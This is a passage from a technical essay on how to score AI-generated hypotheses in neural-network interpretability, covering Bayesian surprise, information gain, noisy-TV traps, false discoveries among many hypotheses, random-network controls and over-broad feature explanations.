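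The interest and utility ratings hardly differ between the four signals, which is the study's most discouraging result for anyone who wants to rank hypotheses by importance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and utility are too subjective to guide a search, but the ratings are equally consistent with the conclusion that hypotheses chosen for Bayesian surprise are no more useful than the others.

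In most domains, the surprises more often moved the model from believing a hypothesis to rejecting it than the other way around. We should expect this if a model proposes plausible hypotheses and some of them fail. But a hypothesis can also fail because the dataset is too small. One example analysis, on Alzheimer's disease, used 80 donors, and an analysis of that size could easily miss a real effect.

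The best evidence that the method can find something true comes from a later collaboration with cancer researchers. Ai2 (2026) reported in September that AutoDiscovery had found more immune activity than expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that researchers had thought provokes little immune response. The team found the same pattern in a second group of patients, then found immune cells around the tumors in laboratory samples. But this is a single success that the system's developer chose to publicize. Users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses by late May, and nobody has reported how many of the surprising ones were confirmed by similar checks.

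### Surprises that earlier findings already implied

The original AutoDiscovery elicited each prior without giving the language model the findings from earlier in the search. Suppose the search has confirmed that a feature fires on case citations, and the next test is whether the feature fires on citations of appeals court decisions. Without the earlier finding, the model might give this a probability of 0.2 before the test and 0.9 after it, which looks like a big surprise. With that finding, the model might have started at 0.8, and the test would have changed its belief only a little.

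Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They took hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had generated in five domains, with three runs of 200 in each domain. They asked GPT-5-mini for its belief in each hypothesis without further evidence, after reading earlier findings from the same run, and after the test. They counted a surprise when the mean belief moved by at least 0.3.

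Runs averaged 85.1 surprises when the model saw no earlier findings. Showing it the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results removed 31.8 of these, or 37%. Showing it every earlier finding removed 28.2, and using Mem0, a commercial memory system, removed 23.5. The longer context therefore cost more without helping the model anticipate results better than the 25 similar hypotheses did.

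The 37% is a net figure. Earlier findings eliminated 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number. In the new cases, the earlier findings had moved the model's belief away from the test's result. The model may have drawn a bad inference in some of these cases, and others may be real exceptions to a pattern, which could be among the most useful findings in a run.

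Experts in neuroscience and social science made a similar judgment about smaller samples, after seeing the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. For 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (29.5%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%), they agreed that the earlier findings were informative enough that the result might not be a real surprise. With so few cases, the true rates could easily be 15% or 40%. The appendix that should describe the study reads "TBA", so it is hard to judge how the experts made these decisions.

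To avoid redundant surprises, Agarwal and colleagues tried rewarding the search only for surprises that remained after the model had read the earlier findings. The search found almost the same number of these as it did with the original reward, probably because the reward only affected which branch the search extended. The system then picked at random from hypotheses already written for that branch, including redundant ones.

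They therefore changed how the system picks a hypothesis:

- A filter discards a candidate if reading earlier findings moves the model's belief in it by more than 0.2. The system can check this before running a test.
- From the remaining candidates, the system chooses the one least similar to its 25 nearest neighbors among the hypotheses already tested.
- The system removes near-duplicates during the search. Previously it had done this only at the end.

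With a budget of 500 hypotheses, these changes together raised the number of remaining surprises by about 31%, or 41 per run. Removing duplicates accounts for roughly half of this increase. The gain over a standard search that also removed duplicates was 13%, or 21 surprises.

Part of that gain comes from how Agarwal and colleagues measured success. The filter uses the same model and the same 25 earlier findings as the final count, so it discards candidates that the count would probably have rejected. It can also discard hypotheses whose tests would be surprising. If earlier findings raise the model's belief in a false hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.8, testing it would produce a large surprise, but the system will never run the test. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when evidence conflicts.

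Expected information gain accounts for redundancy without a separate filter, provided that the observer updates the prior after every test. This is why testing a second sentence with "won't" had an expected gain of only 0.09 bits in the earlier example. The score also handles the misleading case. An observer who is 80% confident would still expect to gain 0.36 bits from a 90% accurate test, because the result might be negative.

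### Moving from data tables to neural networks

The tests of AutoDiscovery described here used tables of scientific data, and none concerned the internals of a neural network. Applying the method to internals would be simple in principle, because agents such as HYVE already write a hypothesis, run an intervention and interpret the result. They would only need to ask a language model for its belief in the hypothesis before and after it sees the result.

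Hypotheses about networks are easier to test and retest than hypotheses about most scientific subjects. Researchers needed a second group of patients and tissue samples to confirm the finding about lobular carcinoma, but they can confirm that a feature fires on case citations by collecting thousands of new sentences and running the network again the same afternoon. If a negative result might come from too little data, they can collect more. They can also intervene on the network, whereas AutoDiscovery could only analyze data that others had already collected.

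Controlling for earlier findings should also work for feature explanations, and may matter even more there. A dictionary of 131,072 features probably contains many that respond to similar text, so an explanation of one will often suggest explanations of its neighbors. An agent could retrieve the most similar features it has already explained before asking the observer for a prior.

The main obstacle is the prior. A language model's training data includes a great deal about breast cancer but probably nothing about feature 24625 of a particular network. The model may therefore be undecided about every claim about such features, in which case almost any result would count as a surprise under the original crossing rule.

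The language model may also reason that most specific claims about an unknown feature are false. Suppose it answers "true" one time in ten before a test and ten times in ten after a convincing success. The surprise is then 4.1 nats whether the claim is "fires on case citations" or "fires on the word 'of'". An agent could collect thousands of such surprises by labeling features one at a time, and the score would not distinguish the labels that matter from those that don't.

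Giving the observer more information before asking for the prior would help. If it has already seen how often the feature fires on each token in the vocabulary, it will expect the result for "of" and might still be surprised by the result for citations. This is the same remedy as including the baseline when measuring information gain. For well-studied circuits, the observer may instead show too little surprise because it has memorized the published findings.

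Bayesian surprise also rewards refutations that leave a feature unexplained. When the contraction hypothesis failed, the observer's belief shifted by 2.43 nats, but the observer still had no good description of the feature. A feature has far more wrong labels than right ones, so an agent could earn surprises by proposing labels that sound convincing and fail. Counting only shifts toward belief would prevent this, but would also ignore some valuable refutations, such as evidence against a published account of a circuit.

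Before relying on a language model's beliefs, researchers could test its calibration on the compiled circuits that Miller and colleagues used, whose workings are known. They would compare the probabilities it states for hypotheses about these circuits with how often those hypotheses are true. If only half of the claims it rates at 80% are true, then some of its surprises reflect poor calibration and provide little information about the network.

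## Noise that looks like surprise

Suppose a television shows snow, with each of its 640 × 480 pixels black or white at random. Every frame has a surprisal of 307,200 bits. If the viewer gave a 1% chance to the set being broken and the first frame convinces them that it is, their belief shifts by log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits, and later frames don't shift it further. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016) call this the snow-screen paradox in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*. They quote Itti and Baldi's description of snow as "the most boring of all television programs" in the long term.

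An agent that studies a neural network could make the same mistake. If it looks for results that are hard to predict, it may use its whole budget on random noise.

### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Expected information gain is supposed to prevent this. With θ for whatever the observer is unsure about and Y for the next result, the formula used earlier for rival hypotheses is

EIG = H(Y) − average over θ of H(Y|θ)

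Researchers call the second term irreducible or *aleatoric* uncertainty. Subtracting it leaves the reducible or *epistemic* uncertainty, which is what a test can remove.

For example, suppose an observer gives each of two units a 50% chance of firing on the next prompt. The observer knows that the first unit fires at random, so both terms are 1 bit and the EIG is zero. The second unit fires either on every prompt or on none, and the observer doesn't know which. The first term is again 1 bit, but the second term is zero, so the EIG is 1 bit.

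The subtraction fails if the observer's hypotheses don't include "this is noise". Suppose the observer wrongly believes that the first unit follows one of 1,024 rules. Each rule predicts every result with certainty, and together they cover every possible sequence of ten results. The observer expects to gain 1 bit from each test. After ten tests only one rule fits, and it has an even chance of failing on the next prompt. If the observer then writes another 1,024 rules that fit the results so far, the observer again expects to gain 1 bit from each of the next ten tests, and this can continue forever.

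Giving "fires at random" a prior of 1% solves the problem. Its probability is still 1% after the first ten results, because some rule was bound to fit them. But the surviving rule takes two more tests to fail, on average. The random hypothesis then has all of the probability, and the EIG falls to zero.

### The noisy TV

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, have known about this problem since the early 1990s. Some programs receive an artificial "curiosity" reward for reaching situations they predict badly. If the environment contains a television showing random images, such a program may keep watching it because the images remain unpredictable.

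In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, with a reward equal to the surprisal of what the agent saw next. Many agents played well without receiving the game's score as a reward, and one discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. But if an environment is random, even a perfect predictor has an average surprisal equal to the entropy of the next observation, so the agent should seek out the most random places. The games hadn't shown this effect, so the researchers turned the thought experiment above into a test.

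The test was a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward only for reaching the goal. Agents never found the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time with it. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

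An early remedy was to reward the decrease in prediction error over time, because errors on pure noise never decrease. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses such a reward. It tests agents on a 30 × 30 grid where half of the cells look the same on every visit and the other half show 200 new random bits each time. Even a perfect predictor would have an average error of about 7.07 on the random half, so an agent that reaches that level has nothing more to gain there.

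Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced *random network distillation* in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. The agent predicts how a fixed random network will respond to its current observation, instead of predicting the future, and gets a reward for its errors. The network always responds the same way to a given observation, so the agent can in principle learn the response. But a noisy screen keeps producing observations that the agent hasn't seen before.

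Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from a standard decomposition:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Variance is the part of prediction error that more experience would remove, so a curious agent should seek it, but the agent observes only the total error. One such agent predicts both the next observation and the likely error of that prediction, then subtracts the expected error from its reward.

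The later version of the paper, *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022), compares this subtraction with other methods in small mazes where one action fills about half of the next observation with random numbers. Ordinary curiosity and random network distillation explored poorly. The subtraction worked, and so did an ensemble, which rewards disagreement among several predictors, but ensembles weren't reliable in all the tests.

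*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tries to separate noise from novelty by learning, after each outcome, a representation of what was unpredictable about it. Such methods don't help with information that is learnable but useless. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a television that always shows new images could trap an agent forever, even if one that flips randomly between a few familiar images could not. An agent that seeks surprise by labeling a network's features one at a time has the same problem.

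### Where chance enters a deterministic network

A forward pass, the computation from a network's input to its output, is deterministic. The same weights and text produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. When the "case citations" explanation predicts that a feature fires on 90% of citations, something about the text determines which citations make up the other 10%. The remaining 0.0635 bits of entropy come from the observer not knowing what that is.

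The noisy TV problem is still relevant. Itti and Baldi list missing information and limited computing resources as sources of uncertainty alongside real randomness. Burda and colleagues warn that a predictor that is too simple, or that sees only part of the environment, can cause the same problem as random events.

Real chance also enters through the way researchers make their measurements:

- A language model usually picks each token at random from the probabilities it computes. Researchers can compare the probabilities directly for a single token, but they generally have to sample long answers.
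- Causal scrubbing and similar tests replace an activation with one from a randomly chosen input, so the result depends on which input they draw.
- A sparse autoencoder begins training from random weights, and a different random seed gives a partly different set of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trains several autoencoders on the same activations and estimates each feature's probability of reappearing. Some features reappear almost every time and others almost never.
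- Any set of test prompts is finite. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain only about 15 from case citations.
- The language model that acts as the observer can give a different answer when someone asks it again, as in AutoDiscovery's repeated questions about belief.

Repeating a measurement reduces only the noise that varies between repetitions. Asking the observer about the same twenty prompts a hundred times gives a precise answer for those prompts, but they may be unusual. Testing a feature on thousands of new prompts can establish when it fires, but not whether another autoencoder would have learned it.

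### A lawful feature that looks random

A feature might compute the parity of a string of 20 random binary digits, firing when the number of ones is odd. Knowing 19 or fewer of the digits gives an observer no information about whether the feature will fire, because the remaining digits determine whether the count is odd or even. The results therefore look like coin flips to an observer who doesn't consider all 20 digits together.

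Including "this is noise" among the hypotheses leads to the opposite mistake. An observer who considers only noise and rules about individual digits will become confident that the feature is random and stop testing it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method has the same weakness. If the agent's predictor can't learn parity, it will learn to predict large errors, and subtracting them will remove the reward for studying the feature.

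Even a correct hypothesis might score poorly if the observer can't apply it reliably. The hypothesis "Fires when the number of ones is odd" gains 1 bit per string, the maximum, with an observer that counts perfectly. It gains 0.53 bits with a language model that gets the parity right 90% of the time and assigns 90% probability to its answers. With a model that is right 60% of the time, it gains 0.03 bits if the model assigns 60% probability to its answers, but loses 1.67 bits if the model always assigns 99%. A short program would be a better observer for such a hypothesis because it can count exactly.

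Changing the input can distinguish parity from chance. Running the same string twice gives the same result, which rules out randomness in the measurement. Changing any one digit always reverses the result. If the result were a fresh coin flip each time, twenty reversals in a row would happen about one time in a million. Some deterministic functions, such as good encryption, would still look random after any number of single-digit changes. A finding of noise therefore means only that a particular observer couldn't predict the result with particular tests.

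An agent could also search for parity rules by brute force, trying all 1,048,575 choices of which digits to count. After 20 random test strings, about one wrong choice would, on average, fit every result by luck.

### The best of 1,000 worthless hypotheses

The same thing happens when scores are noisy. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 hypotheses that all have a true information gain of zero, and a researcher measures each gain with a standard error of 0.01 bits. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest will average 3.24 standard errors. The top-scoring hypothesis will appear to gain about 0.03 bits, more than half of what "legal text" gains in the running example.

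This inflation grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. The best of 100 would appear to gain 0.025 bits, and the best of 100,000 would appear to gain 0.044. (Bold false hypotheses such as "fires on numerals" are less of a problem, because their true gains are well below zero.)

Choosing favorable test passages can also inflate scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored explanations on a mix of random passages and passages where the feature fired most strongly, then rescored them on random passages alone. The scores fell significantly, although the autoencoder's features still did better than the baselines. According to the paper, random passages probably understate how well its method compares, because sparse features fire less often in any given passage.

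Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 hypotheses have a true gain of 0.02 bits and the other 990 have none. On average, 1.6 of the 10 and 1.3 of the 990 will have a measured gain above 0.03 bits. A researcher who publishes every hypothesis above that threshold will be wrong almost half the time and will miss more than eight of the ten with a true gain.

### Fresh data, shrinkage and shuffled labels

The simplest remedy is to retest the leading hypotheses on fresh data. Luck in the first round doesn't carry over, so a worthless hypothesis scores zero on average in the retest, however well it did before. In the table, the retest uses four times as much data per hypothesis, which halves the standard error, and the researcher keeps every hypothesis that scores above 0.01 bits in the retest.

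| First-round threshold | Hypotheses retested | Extra data | Real discoveries kept, of 10 | Worthless hypotheses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 bits | 3 | 1% | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 bits | 28 | 11% | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 bits | 166 | 66% | 8.2 | 3.6 |

Almost all missed discoveries fail the first round, so it makes sense to use a low threshold there and a stricter one in the retest. Collecting fresh data for the retest also has to resample the noise that matters, which usually means using new prompts and new replacement activations as well as new answers from the observer.

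A researcher who can't retest can shrink the estimates toward zero. If true gains are spread around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and a measurement has a standard error of σ, the best estimate is the measured gain multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

assuming that both follow normal distributions. Suppose τ is 0.02 bits. A hypothesis measured at 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03 shrinks to 0.015, while one measured at 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01 shrinks only to 0.024 and moves ahead. If every hypothesis has the same standard error, shrinkage makes the scores more realistic but leaves their order unchanged.

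Shrinkage penalizes hypotheses about rare behavior most, because the researcher has few examples to measure them on. A real discovery about a rare but dangerous behavior could end up near the bottom of the ranking. A researcher can avoid this by collecting more examples, which is often easier than finding a better formula.

Shuffling the labels shows how high a worthless hypothesis can score by chance. The researcher assigns each explanation to the wrong feature, or each set of activations to the wrong passage, then repeats the whole procedure, including choosing the best hypothesis. After many shuffles, the researcher accepts a real score only if it exceeds the best score in at least 95% of them. The shuffling should move whole passages, because neighboring tokens resemble each other and shuffling them separately would underestimate how high a score can get by chance.

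If the shuffled hypotheses behave like the 1,000 worthless ones, the threshold is about 0.039 bits. At that threshold, the chance of accepting at least one worthless hypothesis is only 5%, but a real discovery with a gain of 0.02 bits has only a 3% chance of passing. Missing such discoveries is reasonable when a false claim would be harmful, such as a claim that a model is safe, but the threshold is too strict for choosing which hypotheses to test next, since a retest would catch most of the mistakes.

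### Randomly initialized networks as controls

Shuffling breaks every connection between an explanation and a feature. In a network with random weights, the features still depend on the text but reflect no learning, so scoring them tests whether a high score depends on training.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. In one, they redrew all the weights while preserving the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, and redrew only the other weights. They also ran the trained model on noise by giving each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

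In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores on noise inputs were close to chance, so fuzzing can detect pure noise. It gives random networks high scores because their activations still depend on the input word, so an explanation like "fires on this word" can be correct. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs.

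The trained and random scores differed more in the smaller models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens did separate trained from random models. This entropy rose through the layers of the trained model, as features came to depend less on single words, but tended to stay lower in the random versions.

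Later papers disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they randomize different things. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of three language models, without training an autoencoder. Its scores averaged 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on random ones, where 0.5 is chance. Its unsupervised search found only one feature in the three random networks. That feature fired on 3.4% of the vocabulary, including words as unrelated as "widely" and "itched", and the paper dismisses it as incoherent. The control used only one random seed.

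In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. The encoder determines when each feature fires, and the decoder determines which direction the feature adds back to the activations. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In others, the encoder or the decoder stayed fixed at its random starting values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

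These results are less damaging than they first appear. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to that starting point, so training has plenty of room to change it. Restricting only the decoder also lets training change when each feature fires, which is what most explanations describe. The interpretability comparison used one training run per autoencoder, so it is hard to tell whether the gap of 0.03 is real.

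Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data give stronger evidence that autoencoders can score well with poor features. They built activations from 3,200 known features that fired at widely varying rates. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

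*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that autoencoders trained on a random version of GPT-2 could get high detection scores even though their features didn't reappear when the seed changed. The paper proposes combining explanation scores with stability across seeds.

Each of these controls can also reject real discoveries. Random networks have features for single words, so rejecting every explanation that a random network could match might discard the "can't" feature even if the trained model uses it. Requiring features to reappear under new seeds could discard useful ones, because two autoencoders may divide the same set of directions differently. Individual features in the trained network have no counterparts in a random one, so comparing the two networks can show that a set of scores is uninformative but not which explanations are wrong.

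## Hypotheses that are true but trivial

Retesting on fresh data removes hypotheses that scored well by luck, but trivial hypotheses pass because they are true. An agent that gets credit for every confirmed claim could fill a database with statements that nobody needed to check.

### Four kinds of triviality

Some claims are true by definition or nearly so, such as "This attention head affects the output." The model adds the head's output to activations that every later layer uses, so zeroing the head almost always changes some probability at least slightly. The baseline observer already expects this, so the information gain and the predictive surprise are both zero. Even if the observer is only 99.9% sure beforehand, the Bayesian surprise is just log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.001 bits. The claim becomes informative once it includes which behavior changes and by how much, as in the experiment on James's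 belief.

Other claims follow from what the baseline observer already knows. In the running example, 95% of tokens are English, so even a feature unrelated to language would have about 95% of its firings in English text. This feature has 99.75% of its firings there, and the explanation "English text" has an information gain of only 0.001 bits per token. Its predictive surprise is equally small if the observer uses accurate firing rates. Bayesian surprise is less reliable, for the same reason that it couldn't separate important feature labels from unimportant ones. It is 1 bit for an observer who goes from undecided to certain that the feature fires more often in English text.

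A claim can also predict the model's outputs perfectly by listing them. Take the small induction transformer and strings of the form A B C A B, built from three different letters. Someone could run the model on all 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 such strings and record its outputs in a table. Suppose the model always continues with C and the baseline gives each of the 26 letters an equal chance. The table then gains log₂ 26 ≈ 4.70 bits per string, which is the maximum. The hypothesis that the model copies whatever followed B the first time gains the same amount, and both have a predictive surprise of 4.70 bits. Testing on new strings can expose a table that lists only some of the strings, but not a complete one. The Bayesian surprise is close to zero for an observer who knows where the table came from, because a direct copy of the outputs is almost certainly correct.

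Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Interventions reveal the difference. If an experimenter disables the previous-token head, the induction hypothesis predicts that copying will stop, while the table has no entries for a damaged model. But a complete copy of the network's weights would pass this test, and it would also be explanatorily faithful because every activation matches. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to compress the data in a way that helps someone understand it. They point out that compression alone, as in a zip file, doesn't obviously do this.

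Finally, a useful claim can include a clause that adds no predictions. Suppose an agent writes that the feature "fires on case citations, which the model uses to judge how authoritative a text is", and both halves are true. The second half doesn't change any prediction about when the feature fires, so the information gain and predictive surprise stay at 0.078 bits. Now suppose an observer gives each half a 50% chance, independently, and runs a test of the firing pattern that is right 90% of the time. If the first half passes, the probability of the whole sentence rises from 25% to 45%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.14 bits. The first half alone would have scored 0.53 bits. If the observer had already been sure of the second half, the whole sentence would also have scored 0.53 bits.

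| Claim | Information gain | Predictive surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This head affects the output" | Catches it (0 bits) | Catches it (0 bits) | Catches it (0.001 bits) |
| "Fires on English text" | Catches it (0.001 bits) | Catches it if the firing rates are accurate | Misses it if the observer was undecided |
| Complete table of outputs | Misses it, except under interventions | Misses it, except under interventions | Catches it if the observer knows its origin |
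| "Case citations" with an idle clause | Misses it | Misses it | Lower only if the observer doubted the clause |

A researcher can find clauses that add nothing to a hypothesis's information gain by deleting each clause in turn and recalculating the gain, which amounts to using the shorter hypothesis as the baseline.

Whether a clause is idle depends on the behavior being predicted. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two features from an autoencoder for the language model Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample the features fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each feature's direction to the activations at positions where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the model's score for the word "aim" on most prompts, and the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity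 of 0.943. A clause giving the kind of word is therefore essential for predicting when either feature fires, but adds little to a prediction of how adding the feature's direction changed the score for "aim".

### How non-firing examples change the score

Researchers usually test an explanation on a balanced set, in which the feature fires on half of the examples. The score then depends heavily on where the non-firing examples come from. Suppose a grader answers "fires" for every token that an explanation covers, and all the legal text in the running example is in English. The table gives the grader's balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. Every column uses the same firing tokens.

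| Explanation | Non-firing tokens from the same corpus | Non-firing tokens from other languages | Non-firing tokens from legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 52% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Legal text | 91% | 95% | 45% |
| Case citations | 84% | 84% | 83% |

"English text" scores near chance when the firing and non-firing examples come from the same corpus, and almost perfectly when the non-firing examples are in other languages. The score for "case citations" hardly changes. Even when all the examples come from the same corpus, "legal text" scores higher than "case citations", although its information gain per token is lower. Raising the share of firing tokens from 2% to 50% makes missed firings count for more and false alarms for less, which favors broad explanations.

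The last column uses a contrast set, a test set whose non-firing examples closely resemble the firing ones. It shows that "legal text" doesn't distinguish citations from the words around them. But it also ranks "legal text" below "English text", even though "English text" gains far fewer bits on ordinary text. Contrast sets help find where an explanation is too broad, but a random sample is better for measuring how much information the explanation gives an observer overall. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both, testing each description on random inactive examples and on inactive examples where a similar feature fires.

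In 2024, the research group EleutherAI illustrated the problem with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Random text contains few uses of "stop" that don't activate the feature, so random counterexamples rarely show whether an explanation is too broad.

Similar features are a good source of counterexamples. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Gemma 2 9B that fires on "station", "static" and "Stanford". An expert compared it with a similar feature, which fired only on "state". The first feature appeared to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". A random test of the explanation "words beginning with 'sta'" could easily have missed the exception.

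*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the scores themselves by taking a correct explanation and wrongly marking extra random inputs as positive, until half of the marked inputs are mistakes. A good score should fall, but most of the scores it examined failed either this test or a second test that removes correct labels. For a feature that fires on 2% of tokens, a perfect explanation gains 0.141 bits per token. If the explanation also marks an equal number of wrong tokens, the gain falls to 0.101 bits, but balanced accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%.

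Leaving the test set unbalanced causes a different problem when features are rare. Zhang and Wang consider a feature that fires on one token in 10,000. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing no firings, and any explanation then gets a perfect score if the grader always predicts that the feature won't fire. Zhang and Wang instead ask a language model to rank three examples, one each with low, medium and high activation. In a test on 80 synthetic features, this method always preferred the correct explanation to one that swapped medium and high activations. Scores based on whether the feature fires preferred the correct explanation for at most 22 features, because the swap didn't change when the features fired.

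A contrast set can also overturn a more interesting claim than "English text". Researchers have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text, but the two also differ in vocabulary and style. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the features that best separated the two and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45–90% of the features.

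They then used a language model to search for counterexamples for the remaining features. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated the features, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, and it paraphrased real reasoning so that the features no longer activated. No feature passed every test. The standard was strict, since a feature that responded both to reasoning and to the word "wait" would have failed. But the original comparison couldn't have told such a feature from one that responds only to "wait".

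### Over-broad explanations of real features

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) reported in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic explanations tend to be "overly broad". He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give newer examples in *SAEExplainer*. They trained language models to explain features, and rewarded explanations that another model could use to write text that activates the feature.

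Neuronpedia described one feature of Gemma 2 9B as responding to "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML templates, written from that description, did not activate the feature. The trained model's explanation was about the core library of Dart, a programming language. A sentence based on that explanation produced an activation of 135.54, compared with a previous recorded maximum of 80.589.

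For another feature, GPT-5 wrote "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", while the trained model identified film titles containing the word "Hates". He et al. call GPT-5's explanation a hallucination. But "hates" is a third-person singular verb ending in -s, so the explanation seems to be based on a real pattern but much too broad.

These are selected cases, with one sentence per explanation. He and colleagues also measured success rates on larger samples. For each feature, a language model wrote ten sentences from the explanation, and a sentence succeeded if it reached half of the feature's highest recorded activation. Across six combinations of model and layer, 16–38% of sentences succeeded with Neuronpedia's default explanations and 27–58% with the trained model's. This test favors the trained model, whose training used a similar reward. It also favors narrow explanations,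 since every sentence written from "'stop' after 'don't'" would succeed even though the explanation misses "won't". He and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for high activation makes explanations capture less of a feature's broader meaning.

The paper's test with people is more informative because the texts that didn't activate the feature were similar to those that did. Three annotators read an explanation and chose which of two texts would activate the feature. They were right for an average of 31.00 out of 50 features with Neuronpedia's default explanations and 43.67 with the trained model's. Guessing would give 25. Another of the paper's scores is much easier to pass. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that are "completely unrelated", and the explanation passes if the first five have a higher average activation. "Legal text" would pass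 for the citation feature if one of the five legal sentences contained a citation and the unrelated sentences produced no activation.

He and colleagues also checked whether very different features get similar explanations. They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share of them were also among the 10% with the most similar explanations. If explanations were unrelated to directions, that share would be 10%. It was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 3.74% for the trained model's. Vague wording makes explanations hard to tell apart. Neuronpedia, for example, had described two unrelated features as "technical terms related to" web development and to databases.

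None of these figures is the share of explanations that are too broad, though Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring it. Three experts each sorted all 16,384 features of one autoencoder, with help from a classifier. They judged 45–51% to be well explained and 5–9% to have a pattern that the explanation missed, either because it was too broad or because of some other mistake. They judged most of the rest to have no coherent pattern, in which case a better explanation wouldn't help.

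These percentages are very uncertain. Each expert assigned only 85 to 106 features to a final category by hand, and the classifier labeled the others. On a reference set of 233 features, the classifier's F1 scores were only 0.23 to 0.29 (averaged across categories, where 1 is perfect). The set contained many difficult cases, but its labels also weren't independent, because a member of Kim's team decided them with help from a language model.

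### Content, probability and evidence

Philosophers of science have long argued about why a true claim can be worth so little. Karl Popper's argument in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* goes roughly as follows:

1. The content of a claim is what it rules out.
2. A claim that rules out everything another claim does, and more besides, can't be more probable than the other. For example, if all citations occur in legal text, "fires only on case citations" can't be more probable than "fires only on legal text".
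3. Science aims for claims with a lot of content.
4. Scientists therefore shouldn't choose hypotheses simply because they are probable, since that would favor the emptiest ones.

The second premise is a theorem of probability. The third is disputable, because someone deciding whether a model is safe might reasonably prefer a modest claim that is almost certainly true to a detailed one that may not be. The argument also doesn't show that improbable claims are good. "Fires on numerals" is false, yet it rules out about as much as "fires on case citations". Popper's answer was that a hypothesis must also survive severe tests, which it would probably fail if it were false.

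I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking, used a measure of how strongly a result supports a hypothesis. The *weight of evidence* is

W = log₂ [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)]

where E is the result. Passing a test that is right 90% of the time provides log₂(0.9/0.1) ≈ 3.17 bits of evidence. This amount is the same whether the hypothesis had a prior of 5% or 99.9%, so weight of evidence by itself doesn't penalize trivial claims. It measures how good the test was, while Popper's notion of content concerns how much the claim says.

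The idle clause is a problem for both. Adding "which the model uses to judge how authoritative a text is" increases the citation claim's content, because the longer claim rules out more. A successful test of the firing pattern also raises the longer claim's probability, from 25% to 45% in the earlier example, even though nobody tested the part about authority. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. If evidence for a claim also supports that claim combined with anything else, a researcher could seem to support any statement by attaching it to a well-tested one.

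The usual first reply is that evidence for a whole sentence needn't support every part of it. In the example, the test made the sentence more probable only by making its first half more probable, and the probability of the clause about authority is still 50%.

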